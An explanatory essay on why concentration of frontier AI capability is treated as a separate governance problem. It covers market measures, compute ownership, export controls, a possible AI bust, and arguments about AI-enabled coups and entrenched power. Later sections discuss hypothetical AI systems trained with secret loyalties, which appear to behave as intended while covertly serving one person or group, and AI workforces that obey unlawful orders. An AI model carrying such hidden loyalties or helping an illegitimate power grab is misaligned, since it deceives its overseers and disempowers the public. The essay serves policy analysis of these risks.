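# Why the concentration of AI capability in a few actors is treated as a separate governance problem

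## What concentration of AI capability means

Capability concentration means that only a few companies, governments or individuals can use or direct the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whatever their share of sales. A small number of organisations, usually called frontier developers, build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. People who study AI policy disagree about what kind of problem this is. They disagree partly about facts, such as how long one developer can stay ahead of the rest, and partly because political theorists and competition lawyers mean different things by "power" and "concentration".

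### Power and its extreme concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Because power in this sense is a capacity, a company that has never turned its AI systems against anyone may still hold a great deal of it.

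Power is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. It also reports that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, which suggests how far the world is from having a single centre of power. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for something well beyond present inequality that meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, those actors must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become entrenched, meaning that the people it disadvantages can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse it.

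Acquisition can start from uneven access to software. One country or laboratory might gain a lead gradually and then build on it, or pull ahead quickly if its AI systems begin to improve AI systems. Someone might also suddenly take control of existing systems by hacking them or seizing them through law or force. Uneven access to hardware has a similar effect, since AI systems run on advanced chips in large data centres, and few firms supply these. Stead and Hobbs add a route in which access to AI matters only in combination with something else. A government could combine AI with its existing security apparatus. A developer could offer its systems to everybody and still capture almost all the economic benefit.

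In one account, disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic. Political disempowerment can come through coups, mass surveillance, or companies capturing the bodies meant to govern them. Economic disempowerment can occur when people lose their income from work, or when a firm that owns indispensable infrastructure dictates terms to everyone who depends on it. Epistemic disempowerment can occur because whoever controls the flow of information through AI systems can shape what a population knows and believes.

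Entrenchment most clearly separates Stead and Hobbs's definition from ordinary complaints about powerful firms. They arrive at it largely by asking how concentrated power has ended in the past. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might turn on them, and company heads have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people could withhold their labour, military service or cooperation. Rival countries and companies could overtake a stagnant leader. Leaders died, and values changed. AI systems could weaken each of these checks. Loyal systems could replace officials and workers, a self-reinforcing lead could keep rivals behind, and values built into the systems could outlast the person who chose them. A society might also come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not switch them off.

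Stead and Hobbs use this to sort scenarios and do not assign them probabilities. Capability concentration belongs only to the first step. A few organisations can hold the best AI systems without disempowering anyone, and a company that does become overbearing might still lose a lawsuit or face a new law. Much of the dispute is about how likely the later steps are once the first has happened.

### Three levels

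Capability can be concentrated between countries, between developers and inside a single organisation.

AI capability can be concentrated at the level of countries. In 2026, export controls temporarily restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved. When one government can decide who uses a model, companies and public bodies in other countries depend on that decision, however much they are willing to pay.

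Between developers, the relevant measure is the capability lead, meaning how far one developer is ahead of another in months or in performance. A developer with a lead also chooses who shares in it. Under Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. This had a safety reason, since the partners were meant to find and fix weaknesses before attackers did, but one company still decided who could use a new capability.

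The clearest example of concentration inside an organisation is hypothetical. 80,000 Hours describes "secret loyalties", in which someone trains an AI system to appear to behave as intended while covertly serving one person or a small group. A milder version, without deceit, could occur if a company replaced most of its staff with AI systems. Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, but a company that made this change would leave its decisions to the few who remained.

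Concentration can rise at one level while it falls at another. Ten countries might have equally strong AI projects, each controlled by three officials. Centralisation, which means merging AI development into one project or very few, usually under government direction, reduces the number of developers. How concentrated power is within the merged project depends on who runs it and who can overrule them. 80,000 Hours argues that closer government control of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

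### Market concentration and market power

In competition law, market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most sales in a defined market. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. Concentration is evidence of market power but does not prove it, because a firm with nearly all the sales may be unable to raise its prices much if a newcomer could quickly undercut it.

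The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* gives the examples of five equal firms, which score 2,000, and six equal firms, which score 1,667. Squaring gives large firms more weight. One firm with 40% of sales adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

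Take an invented market in which five firms have 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5% of sales. The index is

1,225 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 25 = 2,500.

If the firm with 20% buys the firm with 5%, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points, to 2,700. (The square of a + b exceeds a² + b² by 2ab.)

Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies may rebut the presumption. The invented merger would trigger it on the index alone, but would narrowly have avoided it under the 2010 guidelines, which required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The stricter index thresholds restore those the agencies used from 1982 until 2010. In February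 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 guidelines were still in effect.

None of these numbers measures capability. Suppose four developers each make a quarter of all sales of AI services, so the index is 2,500. If one of them then builds a much stronger model and keeps it for internal use, capability becomes more concentrated but the index stays at 2,500. The index could also be high because one firm makes most of the sales in a market for running an open-weight model, even though anyone with suitable hardware could get the same capability by downloading the model's trained parameters and running it themselves.

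Merger thresholds also apply only to mergers, so they don't cover a developer that pulls ahead through its own research. Other parts of competition law address the conduct of a single dominant firm. Where market shares are hard to measure, the agencies may count significant competitors instead, which is closer to what people mean when they say there are few frontier developers. Even then, the agencies have to define the market first.

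### Where the concern came from

The worry that a lead in AI could turn into lasting political control goes back at least to the early 2000s. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which wrote up remarks from 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought a singleton could plausibly arise if someone gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up.

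Bostrom saw both benefits and dangers in a singleton. It could end arms races, and one that formed early enough might prevent a state or small elite from using a decisive technological advantage against everyone else. But Bostrom objected that a singleton would concentrate risk in one place. When a single state ruins itself, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and foreign examples can inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it, and surveillance might make it permanent. People who want fewer AI developers and people who fear that outcome can both draw on Bostrom's note.

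The concern entered corporate policy in 2018, when OpenAI published a charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", but did not say how to judge whether a concentration was undue. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. This promise was meant to prevent a reckless race, but acting on it would also have left one fewer frontier developer.

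OpenAI's chief executive returned to the subject eight years later in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that either a few companies could control superintelligence or people could hold power in a decentralised way, and calling the latter "much better". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more political than the old one. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman offers wide access to AI but not a field of many competing providers. Access lets people use a system without giving them control over it. A billion people might use a model while one company decided what it would refuse to do and when to withdraw it. Altman adds that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone and that democratic processes should have a part in them, but this principle does not specify who could enforce it.

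Concentrated power became a research subject in its own right mainly in 2025. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the field on the LessWrong forum, names the writings that shaped it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about people losing influence as institutions stop depending on them. *The Intelligence Curse* is about governments and companies losing their incentive to invest in people whose work they no longer need. The research group Forethought published a report on coups carried out with the help of AI. The survey assumes that researchers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and describes the danger that still comes from the operators. In September 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, listed power concentration among the systemic risks of AI, which arise from AI's place in society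 and can occur without any single system misbehaving.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, warned in *New 80k problem profile* against reading it as a consensus view. Hadshar reported that some researchers fear one person in charge, while others would be nearly as worried if a few thousand people had unchecked power. Some expect the head of an AI company or a head of state to seize power deliberately, while others think economic forces could empower a few people who never set out to rule. Hadshar's own reasons for thinking extreme concentration bad, which Hadshar called "very woolly", were common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. At the time, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

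### Four positions

Some writers hold that concentrated control of AI is a political danger of its own, because whoever controls enough capable AI needs the cooperation of fewer people. Others see it as market and corporate power in a new industry, and think competition law and regulation can deal with it. A third group would prefer fewer developers working to common safety standards, arguing that rivalry tempts companies to skimp on safety. Still others want capability spread widely. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier and proposes a research commons with the resources to compete with them.

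## Why few organisations hold the most capable systems

Whether a remedy for capability concentration could work depends on what keeps the number of frontier developers low. Cheaper training would let more developers in if price is the main obstacle, but it would change much less if a government decides who may buy the necessary chips. Several causes operate at once, and some could reverse.

### The cost of training

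Before selling anything, a developer must pay for pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular kind of work, costs much less, and each answer the model then gives uses only a little computing power. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic example of economies of scale. The fixed cost is high and each extra use is cheap, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

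Average cost per use is F/q + c, where F is the fixed cost, q the number of uses and c the cost of each extra use. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and that each task a customer sets the model costs 10 cents to run. (These figures are invented.) A developer that sells 1 billion tasks has an average cost of

$1.00 + $0.10 = $1.10,

while one that sells 20 billion has an average cost of

$0.05 + $0.10 = $0.15.

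If both charge 20 cents, the larger developer makes a profit of $1 billion and the smaller one loses $900 million, even if their models are equally good.

Economies of scope come from using one pre-trained model for many purposes, such as checking computer code, planning a holiday and editing a report. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 million to adapt to each industry, one developer can serve ten industries for $1.2 billion. Ten specialists that each trained and adapted their own model would spend $10.2 billion in total.

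Both advantages grow as training gets more expensive. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used to train frontier models had grown about 4.1 times a year over the previous 15 years. Spending on it had grown more slowly, about 3.1 times a year, because chips were getting cheaper. Suppose customers buy 100 billion tasks at 20 cents each, and $10 billion is left after running costs to pay for training. That is enough for ten developers at $1 billion apiece. If training rises to $3.1 billion and sales stay the same, only three can break even, but if sales also grow 3.1 times, all ten can. Korinek and Vipra see growing pressure towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, but they leave open whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster.

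Competition on price can make it even harder for developers to recover the cost of training. At a price of 10 cents, no developer in the hypothetical market recovers it. In November 2024, many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra, writing at that time, compare this with the early days of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

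The AI industry resembles social media platforms only in part. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, whereas one ChatGPT user gains little from another. User data helps improve models but is not the main source of improvement, and a developer with less of it can keep up if additional data soon stops helping much. Customers' reluctance to switch protects the leader in both industries. Korinek and Vipra add that a developer's better models speed up work on its next ones, an advantage that platforms lacked.

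Many companies have entered the market so far. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model reached the top three on a widely used ranking. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Its quality-adjusted price index for such models fell by nearly 80% over the same period.

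These figures are better evidence about sales than about capability. The OECD also reports that the number of developers at what it calls the AI economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years. But a model counts as on this frontier if it is the cheapest at its level of quality, so a modest model can qualify through a very low price. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

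Cheaper training methods or sales that grew faster than costs would weaken the cost mechanism. Open-weight models also weaken it, because anyone who downloads one can skip pre-training and go straight to fine-tuning, though somebody still has to pay for the pre-training. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and according to Korinek and Vipra it did so partly because the first of them was well behind the frontier and would have been hard to sell. A company in that position has more reason to release its model's parameters than the leader does.

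### Owning several stages of production

Vertical integration means one firm owns, or controls by contract, successive stages of production. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and puts them into Gmail and its office software. According to *Who owns the world's compute?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google holds about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and its own chips provide around three-quarters of that. The other large cloud companies depend mainly on Nvidia's chips.

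Vertical integration can lower prices by removing repeated mark-ups. If a chip designer adds 50% to its costs and a cloud company adds another 50%, hardware that cost $100 reaches the developer at $225. A firm that did both jobs and added 50% once would charge $150. Korinek and Vipra count this saving among the benefits for consumers, along with better quality control.

The danger is that an integrated firm that also supplies its rivals can charge them more, serve them last or refuse to deal with them. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use its position to stifle OpenAI. Firms can also disadvantage rivals by withholding data. Several companies with large stores of data train their own models on it while restricting what other developers may collect. The OECD warns that integrated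 firms can bundle AI with products people already use and make it hard for them to switch.

A developer that can choose among suppliers is harder for any one of them to pressure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. This arrangement still carries some risk, because three of those five suppliers also develop models, but it is safer than relying on only one.

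### Chips, data centres, data and people

Even well-funded developers can't always buy the chips they need. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, according to the OECD brief. Its share of all AI chips is smaller, because the GPU figure leaves out Google's in-house chips, which are not GPUs. Epoch AI, which counts other designs as well, finds that Nvidia's chips still provide most of the world's AI computing power. It also estimates that around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

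Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced of them using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. New factories are expensive and take a long time to build, so supply increases slowly even when buyers will pay very high prices.

The three largest cloud computing providers had a combined share of 74% in 2023, according to the OECD brief. Ownership of AI chips is a more relevant measure, and the figures are more recent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The exact shares are uncertain because the underlying data doesn't cover every owner.

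Capital spending suggests that the gap will widen. The OECD brief puts spending by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Their plans have grown since. In October 2026 a Fortune article, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, gave about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That is as much as $740 billion from four companies, although some of it has little to do with AI. (Amazon also builds warehouses.)

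However, owning computing power is not the same as using it to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest could in principle support new developers. But Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adding computing power faster than the world as a whole during 2026, so the leaders may use much of the rest themselves.

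Data and skilled people reinforce the advantage. High-quality public text is running out, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Companies that already hold emails, videos and search records can use those instead. Developers can also train on text that models generate, but this requires more computing. Researchers want to work where chips are plentiful, so new entrants have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Universities also struggle to keep the people who would teach the next generation. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

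High profits should eventually attract more chip suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft have followed Google in designing their own chips, which reduces Nvidia's dominance but doesn't help smaller developers. Cheaper memory or new kinds of computing hardware might help them. Electricity, however, could add to large firms' advantage. According to the OECD brief, integrated firms with their own infrastructure can cope better than smaller rivals with high energy prices and disrupted supplies.

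### Models that developers keep to themselves

A developer always has a new model before the public does, if only because it has to test it. In 2026 several disclosures showed how much an unreleased model could do. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Only OpenAI could choose which problems the model attempted, though mathematicians everywhere could read the results.

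Publishing results late does little harm in mathematics, but it is riskier in cryptography. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, according to The Record. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the US encryption standards based on lattices. A company or government with other motives could have kept a stronger attack secret and used it.

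Developers have legitimate reasons for holding models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Such caution protects the public from a faulty product, but it also leaves a capable model with the company that built it.

Developers often share a model with selected organisations before general release, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say gave them an advantage over their competitors. According to the OECD brief, access to the most capable models can also favour companies that are already large in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity or finance. Concentration among developers can spread into other industries this way, even if every customer eventually pays the same price.

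Competition pushes developers to release models sooner. A developer that holds back a model while a competitor sells one nearly as good loses customers, and Korinek and Vipra noted in November 2024 that each of the four leading developers had released or updated its top model within the previous three months. This pressure is weaker when a model is worth more to the company for internal use than for sale, as it might be if it greatly speeds up AI research. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice if developers started keeping such models to themselves, because they measure capability by testing models and can test only the ones they can use.

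### What governments do

West (2026) argued before the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026 that laws and policies had helped to concentrate control of the AI industry in a small group of Silicon Valley firms. West is a severe critic of those firms, and the claim is broad, but governments do affect the number of frontier developers in several specific ways.

Export controls concentrate capability most directly. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to reach the frontier and so concentrates capability in fewer countries. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Korinek and Vipra describe heavy state investment there, including a $47.5 billion fund, although China still depended on foreign suppliers when they wrote. If that effort succeeds, the controls will have concentrated capability in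 the short run but helped to create a second source of chips. Controls on models take effect faster than controls on chips, as the temporary restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 showed, and a government can lift them just as fast.

AI companies are partly responsible for the secrecy around model design. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most AI laboratories published their findings on the subject fairly freely. Korinek and Vipra attribute the secrecy since then to fierce competition. A government that classified such research would restrict access further, because only organisations with security-cleared staff and secure buildings could then build on it.

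Government procurement favours companies that can already meet demanding security requirements. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small compared with the largest firms' capital spending, so the money itself probably did little to keep others out. The suppliers' experience of classified work and officials' growing reliance on them may matter more.

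A national project would have a much larger effect. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Depending on its terms, such a programme could support several developers with public money or combine them into one. Only combining them would be centralisation, though supporting several would still favour companies that were already ahead.

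Some policies concentrate capability by accident. The European Union's data-protection law limits the transfer of personal data between firms. Korinek and Vipra point out that this may protect users' privacy but also strengthen the companies that hold the most data, because rivals cannot easily obtain it. The OECD brief adds that dominant firms may lobby for rules that suit them.

Governments can also try to counter concentration by paying for computing that universities and small companies can use, opening up public data or spreading contracts among more suppliers, but it is difficult to match the scale of private spending. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for domestic chip research and manufacturing, and the European Chips Act €43 billion. Both were exceptional multi-year programmes, yet Amazon alone planned to spend roughly four times as much as either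 in 2026.

### Failures and takeovers in a downturn

Companies are spending this money on the assumption that revenue will follow. If it does not, some will fail and others will buy what is left. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

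The US railroads show how a debt-financed boom can leave an industry with few owners. In Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed recounts that the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Bonds financed more than three-quarters of the boom. Companies owed interest on those bonds regardless of revenue, so when revenue dropped, many could not pay and went bankrupt. After the financial panic of 1873, stronger groups took over the failed companies. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage.

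Parts of the AI industry have borrowed heavily too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, as lenders grew wary of Oracle, the investment group SoftBank and "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. Parekh also says the AI build-out is bigger than that of the railroads, with a peak of 3.6% of US output compared with 2.2% for the railroads. Ahamed puts peak railroad spending at nearly 5%, which would make the railroad build-out the bigger of the two.

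Share prices fell soon afterwards. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The fall was sharp, but far less severe than in 1873. A company whose shares lose a quarter of their value can operate as before if it doesn't need to raise money. Young developers that depend on new investment are therefore more exposed than companies with large profits from advertising or software.

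Even so, the likely buyers looked too weak that autumn for Wheeler's warning to come true. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Lenders were also worried about borrowers including Oracle, one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. A bust might leave fewer dominant firms as well as fewer rivals.

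Large companies have absorbed smaller ones even without a crash. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and link them to a realisation that the market could support fewer and fewer developers. Futurism reported that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its troubles included lawsuits over the deaths of young users, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence of what a general downturn would do.

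Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom with the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s and suggests that a crash could also let buyers outside the industry, namely utilities and investment funds, acquire infrastructure cheaply. If they rented it to anyone who could pay, a small developer might find computing power easier to get after a crash than before it. This benefit would fade as the chips aged, since AI chips become outdated within a few years.

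Regulators could use merger control to block some purchases, but they would find it harder to catch deals that involve only hiring people and licensing software. Open-weight models offer some protection that does not depend on regulators. The Princeton article suggests that a bust could leave these models behind for others to build on. Downloaded copies would keep working after the developer failed, but someone else would have to pay to train the next model.

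## The case that concentrated control is a political danger of its own

A company or government with the best AI systems still depends on its staff, its suppliers and the public. Writers who see a separate political danger in capability concentration argue that AI could end much of that dependence. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who seize power, or keep it illegitimately, need many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.
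2. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work of these soldiers, officials and workers.
3. AI systems may carry out orders that people would have refused.
4. A few people may control the most capable systems.

If all four are true, those few people could rule without anyone else's consent.

### Why refusal matters

Anthropic makes much the same argument in the constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how they should behave. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate ruler would need, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic has an obvious interest in appearing trustworthy, but its own success would increase the danger it describes.

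Under this argument, some gains in power are legitimate. Anthropic judges legitimacy by whether someone gained power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they acted openly. A company that wins customers with a better product meets these tests more easily than one that hides risks from regulators.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of an automated drone army, which could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained people would be more likely to reject. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

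History supports the premise about cooperation, although a coup needs less of it than one might expect. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* and says that soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so during a coup they try to side with whoever they think will win. A minority can succeed if the rest of the army believes it has already won. Mature democracies seldom have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

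Holding on to power takes wider cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society. Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela, also need supporters and must give them justifications they can accept. A leader who could replace reluctant officials with AI systems would have less need for such justifications.

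### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three factors that could make coups more likely. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence.

The most straightforward factor is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, whereas a developer could train AI systems to follow any instruction from one person. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because it anticipates pressure for systems that obey the law. But presidents and company heads could use their existing authority over their organisations to demand obedient systems. For example, an army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state,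 without specifying which comes first. People might not notice the gap until the two conflicted. In a war or other emergency, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had checked for it.

Robots that judge orders for themselves would need instructions for cases where a court and the executive disagree about the law, and they would be of little use to a legitimate government if they refused orders too readily. Existing law may not settle whom military robots must obey. Davidson thinks the US constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the armed forces, but is not confident that its text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

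Secret loyalties in AI systems would avoid public argument altogether, because courts and voters can object only to what they know about. In April 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because this would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be easy to discover. Automated AI research could change that by removing the human staff who might notice. Auditors might also have weaker AI systems than the developers they audit. But detection will improve too, and Forethought does not assume that it will fall behind.

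Exclusive access could be dangerous even if no government or army used AI widely. If everyone had equally capable systems, other groups could use theirs to resist a would-be ruler. Forethought expects access to become less equal, partly because rising costs, automated AI research and centralisation could reduce the number of frontier developers. Fewer people within each developer might also have access. Researchers currently need powerful models for their work, but a company that automated its research could reserve the best models for a few senior leaders. In April 2025, companies did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

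Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Someone with sole access to 1% of a billion such workers would command 10 million, almost seven times Amazon's workforce.

The three factors reinforce one another. Exclusive access to superior advice and research would make it easier to obtain loyal systems, openly or secretly. Secretly loyal systems could in turn fully help one person while performing poorly for everyone else. Competition between developers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because an executive or official could exploit a position inside one of several equally capable developers.

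Davidson admits that a coup by a company is more speculative than one by a head of state, because there is little precedent for it. Arms manufacturers are the obvious comparison, and Davidson knows of none that used its weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons and other manufacturers to join the plot. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and if they all ran on one developer's AI, that developer would not need other companies either. A government could avoid depending on one developer by using several suppliers.

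Making AI systems reliably do what their operators want would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because a leader who distrusted the systems would hesitate to put them in charge of an army.

Forethought acknowledges that all three factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, as their results in mathematics and cryptography show, but proving theorems is weak evidence of skill at political strategy. Systems with open or secret loyalties become most dangerous once governments and armies rely on them, and Forethought wants safeguards such as audits in place before that happens.

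### Wealth and public understanding

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes three routes: power grabs, economic forces that make some actors rich enough to influence or bypass governments, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

The economic route begins when governments no longer depend on most people for taxes. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, because they then work productively and pay more tax. If AI replaced most workers and AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but votes would be almost the only leverage most people had left. Votes could still be enough where institutions are strong. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, although it was already one before it found oil.

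A country or company might also outgrow the rest of the world. No country has more than a quarter of world output today. If one that started with exactly a quarter grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 25 years. (The growth rates are invented.)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a leader might pull further ahead of its rivals without a faster growth path. Suppose two economies follow the same path one year apart. If output doubles every year, the leader is always twice as large. But if growth itself accelerates, so that output goes from 1 to 2 to 8 to 64, the leader is first twice as large, then four times, then eight times. The leader could use this temporary advantage to secure sources of power that nobody has yet claimed. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes quite speculative, and an actor would have to keep its advantage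 for a long time to outgrow the world.

Interference with public understanding is the least studied of the three. Companies and governments could conceal what their systems can do. Events could also move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, and AI advisers could favour the companies that built them, perhaps without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours doubts that this would produce extreme concentration by itself, and says people may already be quite good at resisting manipulation. The greater danger is that people would not recognise a power grab or economic takeover in time to stop it.

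In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Voters are getting rich and do not object. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe. Because this could happen without a coup, it would be hard to say when the country had stopped being a democracy.

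### Why such power might last

Many great inequalities of power have ended, so the case for treating AI differently relies heavily on the claim that it could entrench them. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI systems did all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have no effect, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's. Forethought points out that a coup leader could later replace even close supporters with AI systems, leaving nobody inside the regime able to turn against it. AI systems could also preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died.

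Other countries might still resist, so 80,000 Hours describes having no outside threats as part of the extreme case, in which one power dominates the whole world. Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to such dominance if very rapid progress had already given that country an overwhelming advantage.

This level of security would require very thorough automation. A regime that automated its army but not its power stations would still depend on engineers. It would also need new chips every few years. Someone who seized power in the United States would therefore need the cooperation of TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands until American firms could replace them, which might take a long time even with AI's help.

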